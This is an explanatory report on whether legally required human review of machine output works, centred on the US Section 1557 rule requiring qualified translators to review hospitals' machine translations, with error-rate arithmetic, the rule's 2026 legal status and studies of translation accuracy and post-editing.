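# Does Legally Required Human Review of Machine Output Work? Evidence from Translation, Medicine, Credit and Hiring

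## What do human-review mandates require, and what would count as working?

A human-review mandate is a legal rule that a person must check a machine's output, either before anyone uses it or afterwards if someone asks. Such rules apply to machine translation in hospitals, medical AI, insurers' denials of care, credit scores and hiring software. They all rest on much the same reasoning, that the machine is quick and cheap but sometimes wrong, and that a person will catch its mistakes.

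Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the anti-discrimination section of the 2010 US health law, binds health providers, insurers and programmes, known in the law as covered entities. One of its regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), requires a "qualified human translator" to review a machine translation if accuracy is essential, the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or the language is technical. Limited English proficiency is the US legal term for English that is not good enough for full access to a service. For example, if a hospital uses a translation program on discharge instructions (doses, warning signs, the date of the next appointment) for a patient who reads Spanish and very little English, a qualified translator must review the result before staff give it to her.

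So the sheet waits for a translator to review it. Correcting a machine's translation is called post-editing. Some minutes later the translator approves the sheet and the patient leaves with it. The hospital now has a record of the approval, but it can't tell from that record whether the translator fixed a wrong dose, skimmed a page of fluent Spanish and passed it, or changed a sentence that had been right.

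### Four kinds of mandate

The discharge sheet falls under the strictest kind of mandate, which requires review before every use. Other laws restrict solely automated decisions, in which no person plays a meaningful part. The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, an organisation may leave a significant decision to a machine alone only if the person expressly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it.

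A third kind of rule gives the person affected a right to human review on request. Article 22 also includes this right. If a machine lawfully refuses someone a loan under the contract exception, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the refusal. Finally, some rules reduce an organisation's other duties if a person has taken part in the decision. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), Québec's privacy legislation prohibits no automated decisions but attaches protections to solely automated ones, so an organisation that involves a person avoids those duties.

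In practice, the mandates differ in who initiates the review. Section 1557 requires a hospital to arrange it for every sheet the rule covers. Where review is a right on request, the person affected has to ask for it, and may not know that a machine was involved. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging such a right by the number of requests, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that a complaint will count against them. Under a rule of the Québec type, review is optional. The organisation weighs the price of a reviewer against the duties it would owe without one, so review is more attractive when it is cheap and quick.

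Some laws don't fit a single category. Lawyers disagree about Article 22, which can be read either as a prohibition or as a right of the individual, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). Under the first reading, a bank has to involve a person whether or not a customer complains, while under the second it can wait until a customer objects. The text may also change. Member states agreed a negotiating position on simpler data protection rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but a new law is still some way off.

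The EU's AI Act of 2024 fits even less well. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, credit and hiring, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. Article 14 has one strict review rule, which applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border control may be exempted. Most of this is not yet binding. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties for uses such as credit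 and hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws to August 2028.

Green's article contains the broadest count of what such laws ask of the reviewer. Green searched recent legislation, academic work, news coverage and the manuals of some controversial risk-scoring tools, and kept 41 documents that say something about the human role when governments use algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance and ten concerned the risk tools, which score criminal defendants or families under investigation for child neglect. Green then sorted them by the principle that each put at its centre, and found three approaches:

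| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20, all laws or bills | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Stress human discretion | 14, ten of them about the risk tools | Canada's directive that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

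The rows run from least to most demanding, and nearly half the documents are in the top row. Twelve of the laws and bills in that row also grant a right to human intervention. None of the seven "meaningful" documents defines the word precisely. Green finds that together they point to a reviewer who has the competence and authority to disagree with the machine, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on the machine's answer.

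Green found the survey's 41 documents through searches, so the proportions describe only those documents, not laws worldwide. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal at the time. The survey focuses on government, though Green notes that many of the documents also cover private firms. Green also argues that all three types of mandate give false comfort, but supporting that claim requires evidence about what reviewers do.

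### Three tests

A mandate can succeed or fail in three separate ways, and much of the disagreement about human review comes from running them together.

The simplest test is compliance, meaning whether the review takes place. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) helps show how little this test can establish. It distinguishes a person who acts as a "gate", without whose action no output can take effect, from one who acts as a "switch", able to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone who must approve a program's suggestion before it is carried out is a gate, while someone who has thirty seconds to veto it is a switch. The translator with the discharge sheet is a gate, but so is a required click, "however routine". Baum and Laux conclude that a perfunctory approver can satisfy the wording of Article 22, which depends on human presence, whereas Article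 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

Human review is a mere formality when the reviewer rubber-stamps machine output, approving it without the scrutiny needed to find its errors. European regulators have tried to rule this out. Green quotes the UK Information Commissioner's Office as saying that a decision does not escape Article 22 merely because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. A reviewer who is trying to do the job can still fall short through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and fitting intentions. A translator who has the English original, the authority to hold the sheet back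 and half an hour to read it meets more of these conditions than one with a queue of eighty files and a target of two minutes each.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways an auditor might verify those conditions. With a checklist, the auditor checks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether the overseer has been trained, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while the auditor counts how many bad outputs they notice and correct. Checklists are cheap, but oversight can pass one without catching any bad outputs. Experiments cost far more, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues favour some combination of the two, and add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could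 pass as compliant.

The remaining test, error reduction, is whether fewer wrong outputs reach the people affected. This comes closest to the purpose of most mandates. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The Section 1557 regulation requires both the review and language assistance that is "accurate and timely". By contrast, none of the three approaches in Green's survey sets a level of accuracy that decisions must reach after review.

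Passing one test does not guarantee passing the next. An insurer may have a signature on every file even though no one scrutinized any of them. Less obviously, a reviewer can read every output carefully and still increase the total number of errors.

### The arithmetic of review

That last possibility follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 machine-translated sheets, of which 10% contain an error, and a translator reviews them all. The translator corrects 60% of the wrong sheets; this share is the catch rate. The translator also makes 2% of the correct sheets wrong, by misreading the English, say, or by mistyping a number. That is the spoiling rate. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

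The translator corrects 60 of the 100 wrong sheets, leaving 40 wrong, and introduces errors into 18 of the 900 correct ones. Patients therefore receive 58 wrong sheets. The residual error, meaning the share of outputs still wrong when they reach the person affected, is 5.8%. If the translator reviews only half the sheets, chosen at random, patients receive 50 wrong sheets from the unreviewed half and 29 from the reviewed half, a total of 79, or 7.9%.

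In general, call the machine's error rate e, the share of outputs reviewed r, the catch rate c and the spoiling rate w. The unreviewed outputs contribute (1 − r)e to the residual error. The reviewed ones contribute r[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w], the errors missed plus the errors made. Adding the two and simplifying gives:

residual error = e − r[ec − (1 − e)w]

The term in square brackets is the net benefit of reviewing one output, errors removed minus errors added. Reviewing a larger share of outputs increases the total benefit if this term is positive and the total harm if it is negative. If review helps, a right to request it that one person in a hundred uses can deliver only a hundredth of the benefit of full review, unless those who ask are much more likely than average to have received a wrong decision.

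If the translation program improves until only 2% of sheets are wrong, 20 sheets in every thousand will contain errors. The same translator corrects 12 of these and misses 8, but also introduces errors into about 20 of the 980 correct sheets. Patients then receive about 28 wrong sheets per thousand, so full review raises the error rate from 2% to about 2.8%.

Review breaks even when it removes as many errors as it adds, which happens when ec = (1 − e)w, or e = w/(c + w). For this translator, the break-even error rate is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. The translator's catch rate is thirty times the spoiling rate, so review reduces total errors if the machine produces more than one wrong output for every thirty correct ones.

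| Machine error | Residual error after full review | Share of outputs the reviewer changes | Share of those changes that fix an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 13.6% | 88% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 4.9% | 61% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 38% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 23% |

The case for review weakens as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. However good the machine becomes, the error rate under full review cannot fall below the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct outputs, here 2%. If the machine errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors must spoil fewer than about six in a thousand correct outputs to reduce the overall number of errors. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that people often end up overseeing the machines that were meant to overcome their imperfections.

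Leaving out the spoiling rate can hide all this. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that human reviewers are always right. With c at 100% and w at zero, the formula reduces to e(1 − r), so more review is always better. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) drops that assumption. Its theoretical framework for software that reads invoices and bank statements separates errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changes, and cases the reviewer passes on to someone else.

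Reviewers can spoil correct output as well as catch errors. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested review with AI models in place of humans. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the first model could then revise. When the model reviewed its own work, it detected more errors than any other reviewer, but accuracy did not rise significantly, because it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. A reviewer from a different model family found fewer errors but produced the only significant gain. The damage from self-review was limited because the answering model kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that were rejected. It changed the other three to wrong answers, so self-review spoiled about 6% of the correct answers. The experiment does not measure how often human translators or doctors spoil correct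 output, but it does show that a high catch rate alone is not enough to establish that review improves accuracy.

The formula is a simplification too, because it treats c and w as fixed. A better machine may leave errors that are harder to catch, and a bored reviewer may change very little, which lowers both rates. If the reviewer approves everything unchanged, both rates are zero and residual error equals machine error, so the review does no good and no direct harm. The formula also counts all errors equally. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of narrative with an amount of 1,250.00 that comes out as 12,500.00. A reviewer who catches errors of the second kind but introduces a few of the first may be worth having even well below the break-even point.

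But review costs money, and Lonkar shows that it lowers expected loss only if it cuts the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, review must cut the error rate by more than two percentage points. The translator in the example cuts the error rate by 4.2 points when the machine errs 10% of the time, but by only 1.1 points when the machine errs 5% of the time.

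### Why the override rate is not enough

Organisations rarely know e, c or w, because all three depend on establishing which outputs were actually wrong. They usually know the override rate, which is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. Regulators have also relied on this measure. According to Green, both the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the EU's former data protection working party warn that decisions should count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often.

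In the terms used above, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)w. That is one number made from three unknowns, and very different situations produce the same value:

| | Machine error | Catch rate | Spoiling rate | Override rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, attentive reviewer | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Poor machine, inattentive reviewer | 10% | 18% | 0.2% | 2% | 8.4% |
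| Good machine, meddling reviewer | 2% | 60% | 10% | 11% | 10.6% |
| Poor machine, competent reviewer | 15% | 70% | 0.6% | 11% | 5.0% |

A regulator who sees only a 2% override rate cannot tell the top row from the one below it, although patients in the second case receive about twenty times as many wrong sheets. A high rate is no more reassuring, because the meddling reviewer overrides the machine just as often as the competent one but multiplies its errors fivefold. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* likewise argues that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and that auditors should read it together with reviews of individual cases.

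Real override rates are even harder to interpret, because the expression leaves out changes that neither fix nor introduce errors. A translator who swaps one correct phrase for another has overridden the machine without changing the error rate. Such changes could make up much of the total number of overrides in post-editing, where matters of taste often come up.

Measuring the rates separately requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the reviewer. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, give an estimate of the catch rate, provided they resemble the machine's real mistakes. Outputs already known to be correct give the spoiling rate, and a second, independent check of the final output gives the residual error. The samples have to grow as the machines improve. Lonkar calculates that an auditor must examine about 2,995 independent cases and find no errors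 to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand.

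## What does Section 1557 require of machine translation, and is it followed?

One sentence in the federal regulations, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), requires human review of hospitals' machine translations. A translation must be reviewed if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex, non-literal or technical.

A letter telling a woman that she is about to lose Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, affects her benefits, so a translator has to review the machine translation even if the wording is plain. A dosing schedule needs review because accuracy is essential. Most laboratory reports need it because they contain technical language, and ordinary hospital prose needs it when it contains non-literal idioms, such as "the nurse will walk you through the form". Directions to the car park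 probably meet none of these conditions.

Hospitals make these judgements themselves, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the regulations, did not list the documents that the review duty covers. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), which contains all the Section 1557 regulations, does list eleven kinds of document for a separate duty, which is to include a notice offering free language help. They include consent forms, discharge papers, bills and notices denying benefits.

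A neighbouring clause makes the boundary even less clear, because it requires a hospital to use a qualified translator whenever the regulation obliges it to translate something. HHS states in the explanation published with the current rule, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), that this clause applies whether a person or a machine produces the translation. Read strictly, that makes unreviewed machine translation lawful only for text that the hospital had no duty to translate. But HHS also accepts that hospitals will hand out some unreviewed machine translation, and recommends that they warn patients it may contain errors. The two positions are consistent only if hospitals have no duty to translate low-stakes text.

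The rule defines machine translation as automated translation "without the assistance of or review by a qualified human translator", so a text legally stops being machine translation once such a translator has reviewed it. This matters for commercial products that include some human checking. When a commenter warned that vendors might sell checking too superficial to serve the rule's purpose, HHS replied that any such product must include review by a qualified human translator. The definition also describes machine translation as "text-based", which HHS reads to include apps that translate speech. However, a system that turns spoken English directly into spoken Spanish, with no written text in between, does not fit the wording well.

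### Who must comply, and who may review

Section 1557 covers hospitals, clinics, doctors' practices, pharmacies, nursing homes and insurers that receive financial assistance from HHS. It also covers HHS itself and the insurance marketplaces that the Affordable Care Act created. If an organisation's main business is health care or health insurance, the rule applies to everything it does, including work that no federal money supports. In 2024 HHS began to count payments under Medicare Part B, the part of the federal insurance programme for older people that pays for doctors' services, as financial assistance. The rule therefore now covers practices whose only federal income comes from Part B. It does not apply to employers when they provide health benefits to their own staff.

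These provisions cover patients whose primary language is not English and whose ability to read, write, speak or understand English is limited. A patient who speaks English easily with nurses may still need a translated discharge sheet. A native English speaker who reads poorly has no claim under these provisions, because HHS bases them on the ban on national-origin discrimination.

A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in written English and another written language. They must translate "effectively, accurately, and impartially", using the necessary specialised vocabulary and without changing, omitting or adding anything. They must also follow professional ethical principles, including confidentiality. One commenter asked HHS to require certification or a formal test of competence. HHS declined because, as it had said about interpreters, certification standards are inconsistent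 and many languages have no certificate. Each hospital decides how to assess its translators.

HHS did set one limit on that freedom. In a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), its Office for Civil Rights reminded health organisations that an employee's own claim to be proficient is insufficient. A hospital's approval of a nurse as "qualified bilingual staff" doesn't make her a qualified translator either, since that category covers only spoken language. Knowing the right variety of a language also matters because, as HHS points out, a Spanish word may mean different things to patients from Puerto Rico and Mexico.

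These criteria describe someone who can translate. The definition requires no training or experience in reviewing a machine's fluent output, which is a different task.

### How the duty entered the regulation

The first Section 1557 regulation, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2016), required qualified translators but had no clause on machine translation, which HHS addressed in the accompanying commentary. According to Slator, a translation trade publication, HHS wrote that some automatic translation could lead to serious misunderstandings in medical documents and was highly unreliable for certain languages. HHS also wrote that an organisation whose only tool was machine translation would not meet its obligations unless a qualified translator checked the output and corrected any mistakes. The commentary explained the regulation but was not part of it, so Slator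 overstated its legal force in calling this probably one of the first pieces of legislation on post-editing anywhere.

HHS replaced much of the 2016 regulation in 2020. The new version kept the definition of a qualified translator and, like the old one, contained nothing on machine translation. It also weakened related duties. For many insurers, it covered only the plans that directly received federal money, and it set a four-factor test for language access: how many people with limited English proficiency an organisation served, how often it dealt with them, how important the service was, and what resources the organisation had.

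In August 2022 HHS proposed to add the review duty to the regulation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* quotes the department's reasons. HHS conceded that the technology had become more accurate, but said that an inaccurate translation could still have significant consequences and that every study in its literature review had found error rates too high for actual deployment. Those studies predate the language models that hospitals can use today. HHS's reasoning and the benefit of review both depend on the machine error rate, which may have fallen a long way since then.

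The proposal, most of which was not about translation, drew 85,280 comments. Some commenters wanted a translator to check every machine translation. One cited a state health department's website on which Google Translate had turned a statement that the COVID-19 vaccine "is not required" into Spanish for "is not necessary". The Spanish sentence is grammatical, and a reader could easily take it as medical advice. Insurers and some providers countered that machine translation could save money, and others complained that the rule made too little allowance for future improvements or urgent situations.

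HHS kept the three conditions, saying they appropriately balanced the convenience of a technology with "significant potential for error" against how critical communication is in health care. It promised to monitor the technology and revisit the rule if needed. It also restored full coverage of insurers and replaced the four-factor test with an approach that gives substantial weight to how important a communication is to the patient. The review duty took effect on 5 July 2024, but covered entities had another year to adopt the required written language procedures.

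The 2024 rule gave the duty to review machine translation a firmer legal basis than the 2016 commentary did, but on its face it covers less. In 2016, HHS expected review of any document that an organisation translated by machine alone to meet its obligations. The current clause requires review only when one of the three conditions holds.

### What the regulation leaves open

The regulation does not define "review". A translator might compare every line with the English, or read only the Spanish and look for sentences that sound wrong, which would miss a fluent sentence containing the wrong dose. HHS's December 2024 letter describes review as a way "to ensure accuracy" and elsewhere refers to proofreading and checking, but only the department's 2016 commentary mentioned editing. Under the present wording, a translator who notices a mistake and releases the translation without correcting it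 has arguably still reviewed it.

In that case the hospital would probably break a separate requirement, that language assistance be accurate. HHS warns that an inaccurate or incomplete translation may violate this standard, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not distinguish minor errors, such as a misspelt street name, from dangerous ones, such as a tenfold overdose. Assistance must also be timely, which HHS declined to define, saying that no one definition would suit every situation. A hospital therefore has to decide how long a patient can reasonably wait for a reviewed sheet, and a translator who takes longer to catch more errors may deliver it late.

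The most consequential gap is that nothing requires covered entities to record whether a machine produced a translation, who reviewed it, how long the review took or what changed. They must document staff training and, if they have at least fifteen employees, grievances, and keep those records for three years. They must also list their translated materials, with the languages, dates of issue and instructions for finding the electronic versions. An inspector could ask about each item on that list, but a hospital that had kept no drafts or reviewers' names could answer only from memory. Sheets that a hospital generates for one patient and never uses again may not appear on the list.

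The regulation explicitly lets an untrained adult, or even a child, interpret for a short time when someone is in imminent danger, but it has no such exception for machine translation. HHS supplied one in its commentary, using the example of a paramedic who has to treat a patient at once and has no other language help. The paramedic may reasonably use an app while someone finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the machine's output afterwards, as soon as practicable. This check can't undo an instruction that the patient has already followed, though it might correct a wrongly recorded allergy. The check also requires a saved copy of the exchange, which the regulation does not tell anyone to keep.

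Neither the text nor the commentary contains an exception for languages in which a hospital cannot find a qualified translator. If no one is available to review a machine-translated consent form in a rarely written language, the hospital can't lawfully rely on the translation and would need an interpreter to explain the form aloud.

The December 2024 letter makes the rule slightly less clear. The regulation requires review if *any* of the three conditions holds, so a text is exempt only if none of them holds. The letter describes a text as exempt if it is not critical, if accuracy is not essential, "or" if the language is not complex or technical. Read literally, this would exempt a simply worded consent form. The regulation prevails, and the letter carries a note that it does not bind the public, but a busy compliance officer might read the letter instead of the regulation.

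### Legal status in December 2026

The duty appears to remain in force. On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule because HHS had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a Federal Register notice on 2 June 2026. Section 92.201 is not among them, and HHS wrote that the "other provisions of the 2024 Rule remain in force". The sentence requiring review was still in the eCFR on 20 July 2026.

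Three days later HHS announced a change to its separate regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, and Section 1557 uses both that ban and its enforcement procedures. Until July, the Title VI regulations also prohibited disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than others without any intention to discriminate. HHS removed those provisions, arguing that they went beyond the statute. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS skipped the usual step of publishing a draft for public comment and that the change took effect immediately.

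A hospital might give patients unreviewed Spanish consent forms purely to save money. Under a disparate-impact standard, officials could act because the practice harms people of certain national origins, whatever the hospital's motive. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, explained before the change that both Title VI and Section 1557 covered such unintentional discrimination. Now that officials can no longer use that standard under Title VI, they would have to show intent when relying on the general ban. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, together with other evidence.

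Section 92.201(c)(3) is a specific instruction that does not depend on the general ban in this way. A hospital that uses machine translation for a consent form without a translator's review breaks it, regardless of motive or any statistical pattern. On paper, HHS can therefore enforce the duty as before.

The July change makes the duty easier to attack, however. HHS bases its language rules on the prohibition of national-origin discrimination. If that prohibition covers only intentional acts, a hospital facing penalties could argue that HHS had no authority to require review from organisations that did not intend to discriminate, and it could quote HHS's own reasoning about Title VI. The counterargument is that Section 1557 is a separate law, under which Congress authorised HHS to write regulations. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights*,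 an opinion piece, argues that Section 1557 and other later civil rights laws followed the disparate-impact model because they too aimed to make federal programmes inclusive. A hospital's lawyers would be unwise to treat the review duty as optional until a court rules on the point.

Private lawsuits offer limited help. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations. That left enforcement to the agencies, and HHS has now given up its share. A patient who sued over an unreviewed translation could face the same obstacle if the court decided that the review requirement covers more than intentional discrimination.

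The Justice Department, which coordinates federal civil rights enforcement, has encouraged machine translation. It did so in guidance issued in July 2025, following President Trump's order making English the country's official language. Guidance cannot repeal a regulation. *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), from the National Immigration Law Center, makes a broader version of this point. The guidance's encouragement is also compatible with Section 1557, which lets hospitals use machine translation as much as they like if a translator reviews the important texts. But administrators who follow the guidance may overlook that requirement.

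### Enforcement and compliance

HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule by investigating complaints and reviewing organisations' compliance. It first seeks a voluntary settlement. If that fails, it can start proceedings to suspend or end an organisation's federal funding, which would do most hospitals severe financial harm. The regulation doesn't require hospitals to keep records of translation reviews, but investigators have some leverage because a hospital can be found noncompliant just for refusing to hand over information.

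HHS does not appear to have announced any enforcement action over an unreviewed machine translation. This is weak evidence of compliance, because complaints are unlikely to reveal such cases. A patient who reads only Spanish can't compare her discharge sheet with the English original, and if the translation is fluent, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. Anyone who knew both languages could spot the vaccine mistranslation because it was on a public website, but a discharge sheet is given to only one patient. Some commenters asked HHS to make hospitals tell patients whenever a machine had translated a text. HHS recommended a warning only for text that needs no review, so patients have no way to tell whether a text that does need review received it.

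No one appears to have measured how much of the machine-translated text covered by the rule is reviewed by a qualified translator. The available research addresses related questions. A 2025 study examined the login pages of patient portals, the websites where patients read test results and messages, at 511 hospitals. An outsider can see from a login page which languages a hospital offers, but not whether a translator wrote or reviewed the text. An English-only page does not breach the review duty, which applies only when a hospital uses machine translation, but it may breach the broader duty to take reasonable steps towards meaningful access.

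Surveys of clinicians can show how many doctors and nurses use translation apps at work, which would give a rough idea of how much machine output is in use. But a doctor who types a sentence into a phone at the bedside may not know whether a translator later checks it, and one who suspects that the practice breaks a federal rule has a reason to under-report it. Measuring review directly would require a sample of machine-translated documents from several hospitals, with the machine's draft, the final version and the reviewer's name for each. Hospitals could provide these if their software saved them.

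Outside health care, at least 32 of California's 58 county courts used a translation application without human review at some time between about 2020 and 2026, according to a count by advocates. The count doesn't measure how many litigants received a wrong translation. Section 1557 does not cover courts, so the case can't show whether hospitals obey it, but it suggests that public bodies with serious duties to the people they serve may use unreviewed machine translation for years. The National Center for State Courts, which advises state judiciaries, and the city of Washington, D.C., have both issued guidance on machine translation, but that guidance doesn't carry the threat of lost funding that Section 1557 does.

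Some machine translation would go unreviewed even if every hospital complied fully. The duty applies to covered entities, so it does not cover a patient or relative who uses an app at home to translate an English document they were given, as caregivers in a 2026 study did. Patients may also decline a hospital's language help.

The effect on errors could be large. In the invented example used earlier, the machine gets 10% of sheets wrong, and the translator corrects 60% of the wrong sheets and spoils 2% of the correct ones. Suppose that 1,000 patients need a Spanish sheet. The hospital gives 400 of them a reviewed translation and the other 600 a sheet in English, which they translate with an app as accurate as the hospital's machine. About 23 patients in the first group and 60 in the second would end up with a wrong sheet, or 8.3% of the total. The hospital could truthfully report that a translator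 had reviewed every machine translation it issued, but the error rate among its patients would be closer to the 10% expected with no review than to the 5.8% expected with full review.

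## Does a translator's review remove the errors of machine translation?

How much a review can achieve depends first on how often the machine is wrong. Some of the most detailed figures for discharge instructions come from *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), which used 34 instruction sheets issued by Seattle Children's Hospital in 2023 and 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated all of them into Spanish, Vietnamese, simplified Chinese and Somali. The researchers divided the sheets into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, and other professional translators scored every section without knowing whether a person or the machine had translated it. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay care, impair care or harm the patient.

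| Language | Sections with an impactful error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole sheets with one: machine | Whole sheets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The scorers' examples show that some of these errors are harder for a reader to notice than others. One translation told parents to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feeding, where the English had a nasogastric tube, which runs through the nose to the stomach. Another warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation, which most parents would recognize as a mistake. A third kept the words "I do not feel good" but left out the next sentence, which told the child to take rescue medication. Nobody could notice that omission without the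 English original.

The law relies on professional translators like these to do the reviewing, yet their own Chinese translations contained an impactful error in one section in five and in more than half of all sheets. Some of those errors may be differences of opinion, since a single translator scored each section. Strict scoring would inflate the machine's error rates too, so the gap between machine and professional is more trustworthy than either figure alone. In Spanish there was no gap by section. The machine made errors in 8 sheets and the professionals in 4, but with only 34 sheets that difference could easily be chance.

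These figures are for one tool of an older type. The hospital chose Azure's translator, which is built only for translation, over a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT), partly because its informatics leaders feared a language model would invent text.

### What editing adds

The most direct test of the workflow that Section 1557 requires comes from Boston Children's Hospital. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) produced three versions of 20 discharge texts in six languages: Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the first version alone, a professional linguist post-edited GPT-4o's draft for the second, and a different linguist from the same translation company wrote the third from scratch. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then scored the versions from 1 to 5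 without knowing how each was made.

Evaluators preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, GPT-4o alone scored only 2.4 for overall quality, while the post-edited version scored 3.9 and the professional translation 3.6. Post-edited versions also scored higher than professional translations in Spanish and Bengali, and about the same in Arabic, Chinese and Somali.

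Editing was also faster, averaging 7.1 minutes per text against 16.8 for translation from scratch. The texts averaged 75 words. At the same pace, the median Seattle sheet of 243 words would take about 23 minutes to edit and 55 to translate. Editing would save about half an hour of work, but it may not get the sheet to the patient much sooner. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals commonly wait several days for a professional translation, so most of the delay must come from something other than translating.

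The time saved varied a great deal by language:

| Language | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Editing the Armenian draft took nearly as long as translating from scratch, which makes sense because the draft was bad. The Somali result is harder to explain. GPT-4o's Somali draft was also among its worst, yet editing it took less than half as long as editing the Spanish draft, which was already about as good as a professional translation. The edited Somali scored below the professional version on fluency and on adequacy, meaning how much of the original information survives.

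The Somali linguist may have fixed only the obvious problems, which would explain both the short editing time and the lower scores. But Arabic editing was even quicker, and edited Arabic roughly matched professional Arabic overall. The edited Somali also matched the professional version on meaning, risk of clinical harm and overall quality. Only two linguists per language scored adequacy and fluency, so the shortfall depends on two people's judgement. The linguists also timed themselves, and a single fast worker could account for the difference in time. A count of the words changed in the Somali drafts would be much better evidence of light editing than the time taken.

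The study leaves the central question about mandates partly open, because it measured opinions of the text and did not count the errors that the editors missed. It therefore gives no catch rate, and a high average score is compatible with one wrong dose in twenty sheets. The evaluators agreed with one another only moderately in five of the six languages. Editors handling 20 short texts for a study may also be more careful than a translator with a full queue. No patients used the sheets, so the study does not show whether people would take their medicine more safely.

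### How many errors do translators miss?

Measuring the share of errors that translators catch requires knowing what the errors are, so Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, planted 13 serious errors in machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts. They gave the texts to 24 professional translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. Some translators saw highlights on words that might be wrong. The six who worked without highlights corrected 44% of the planted errors.

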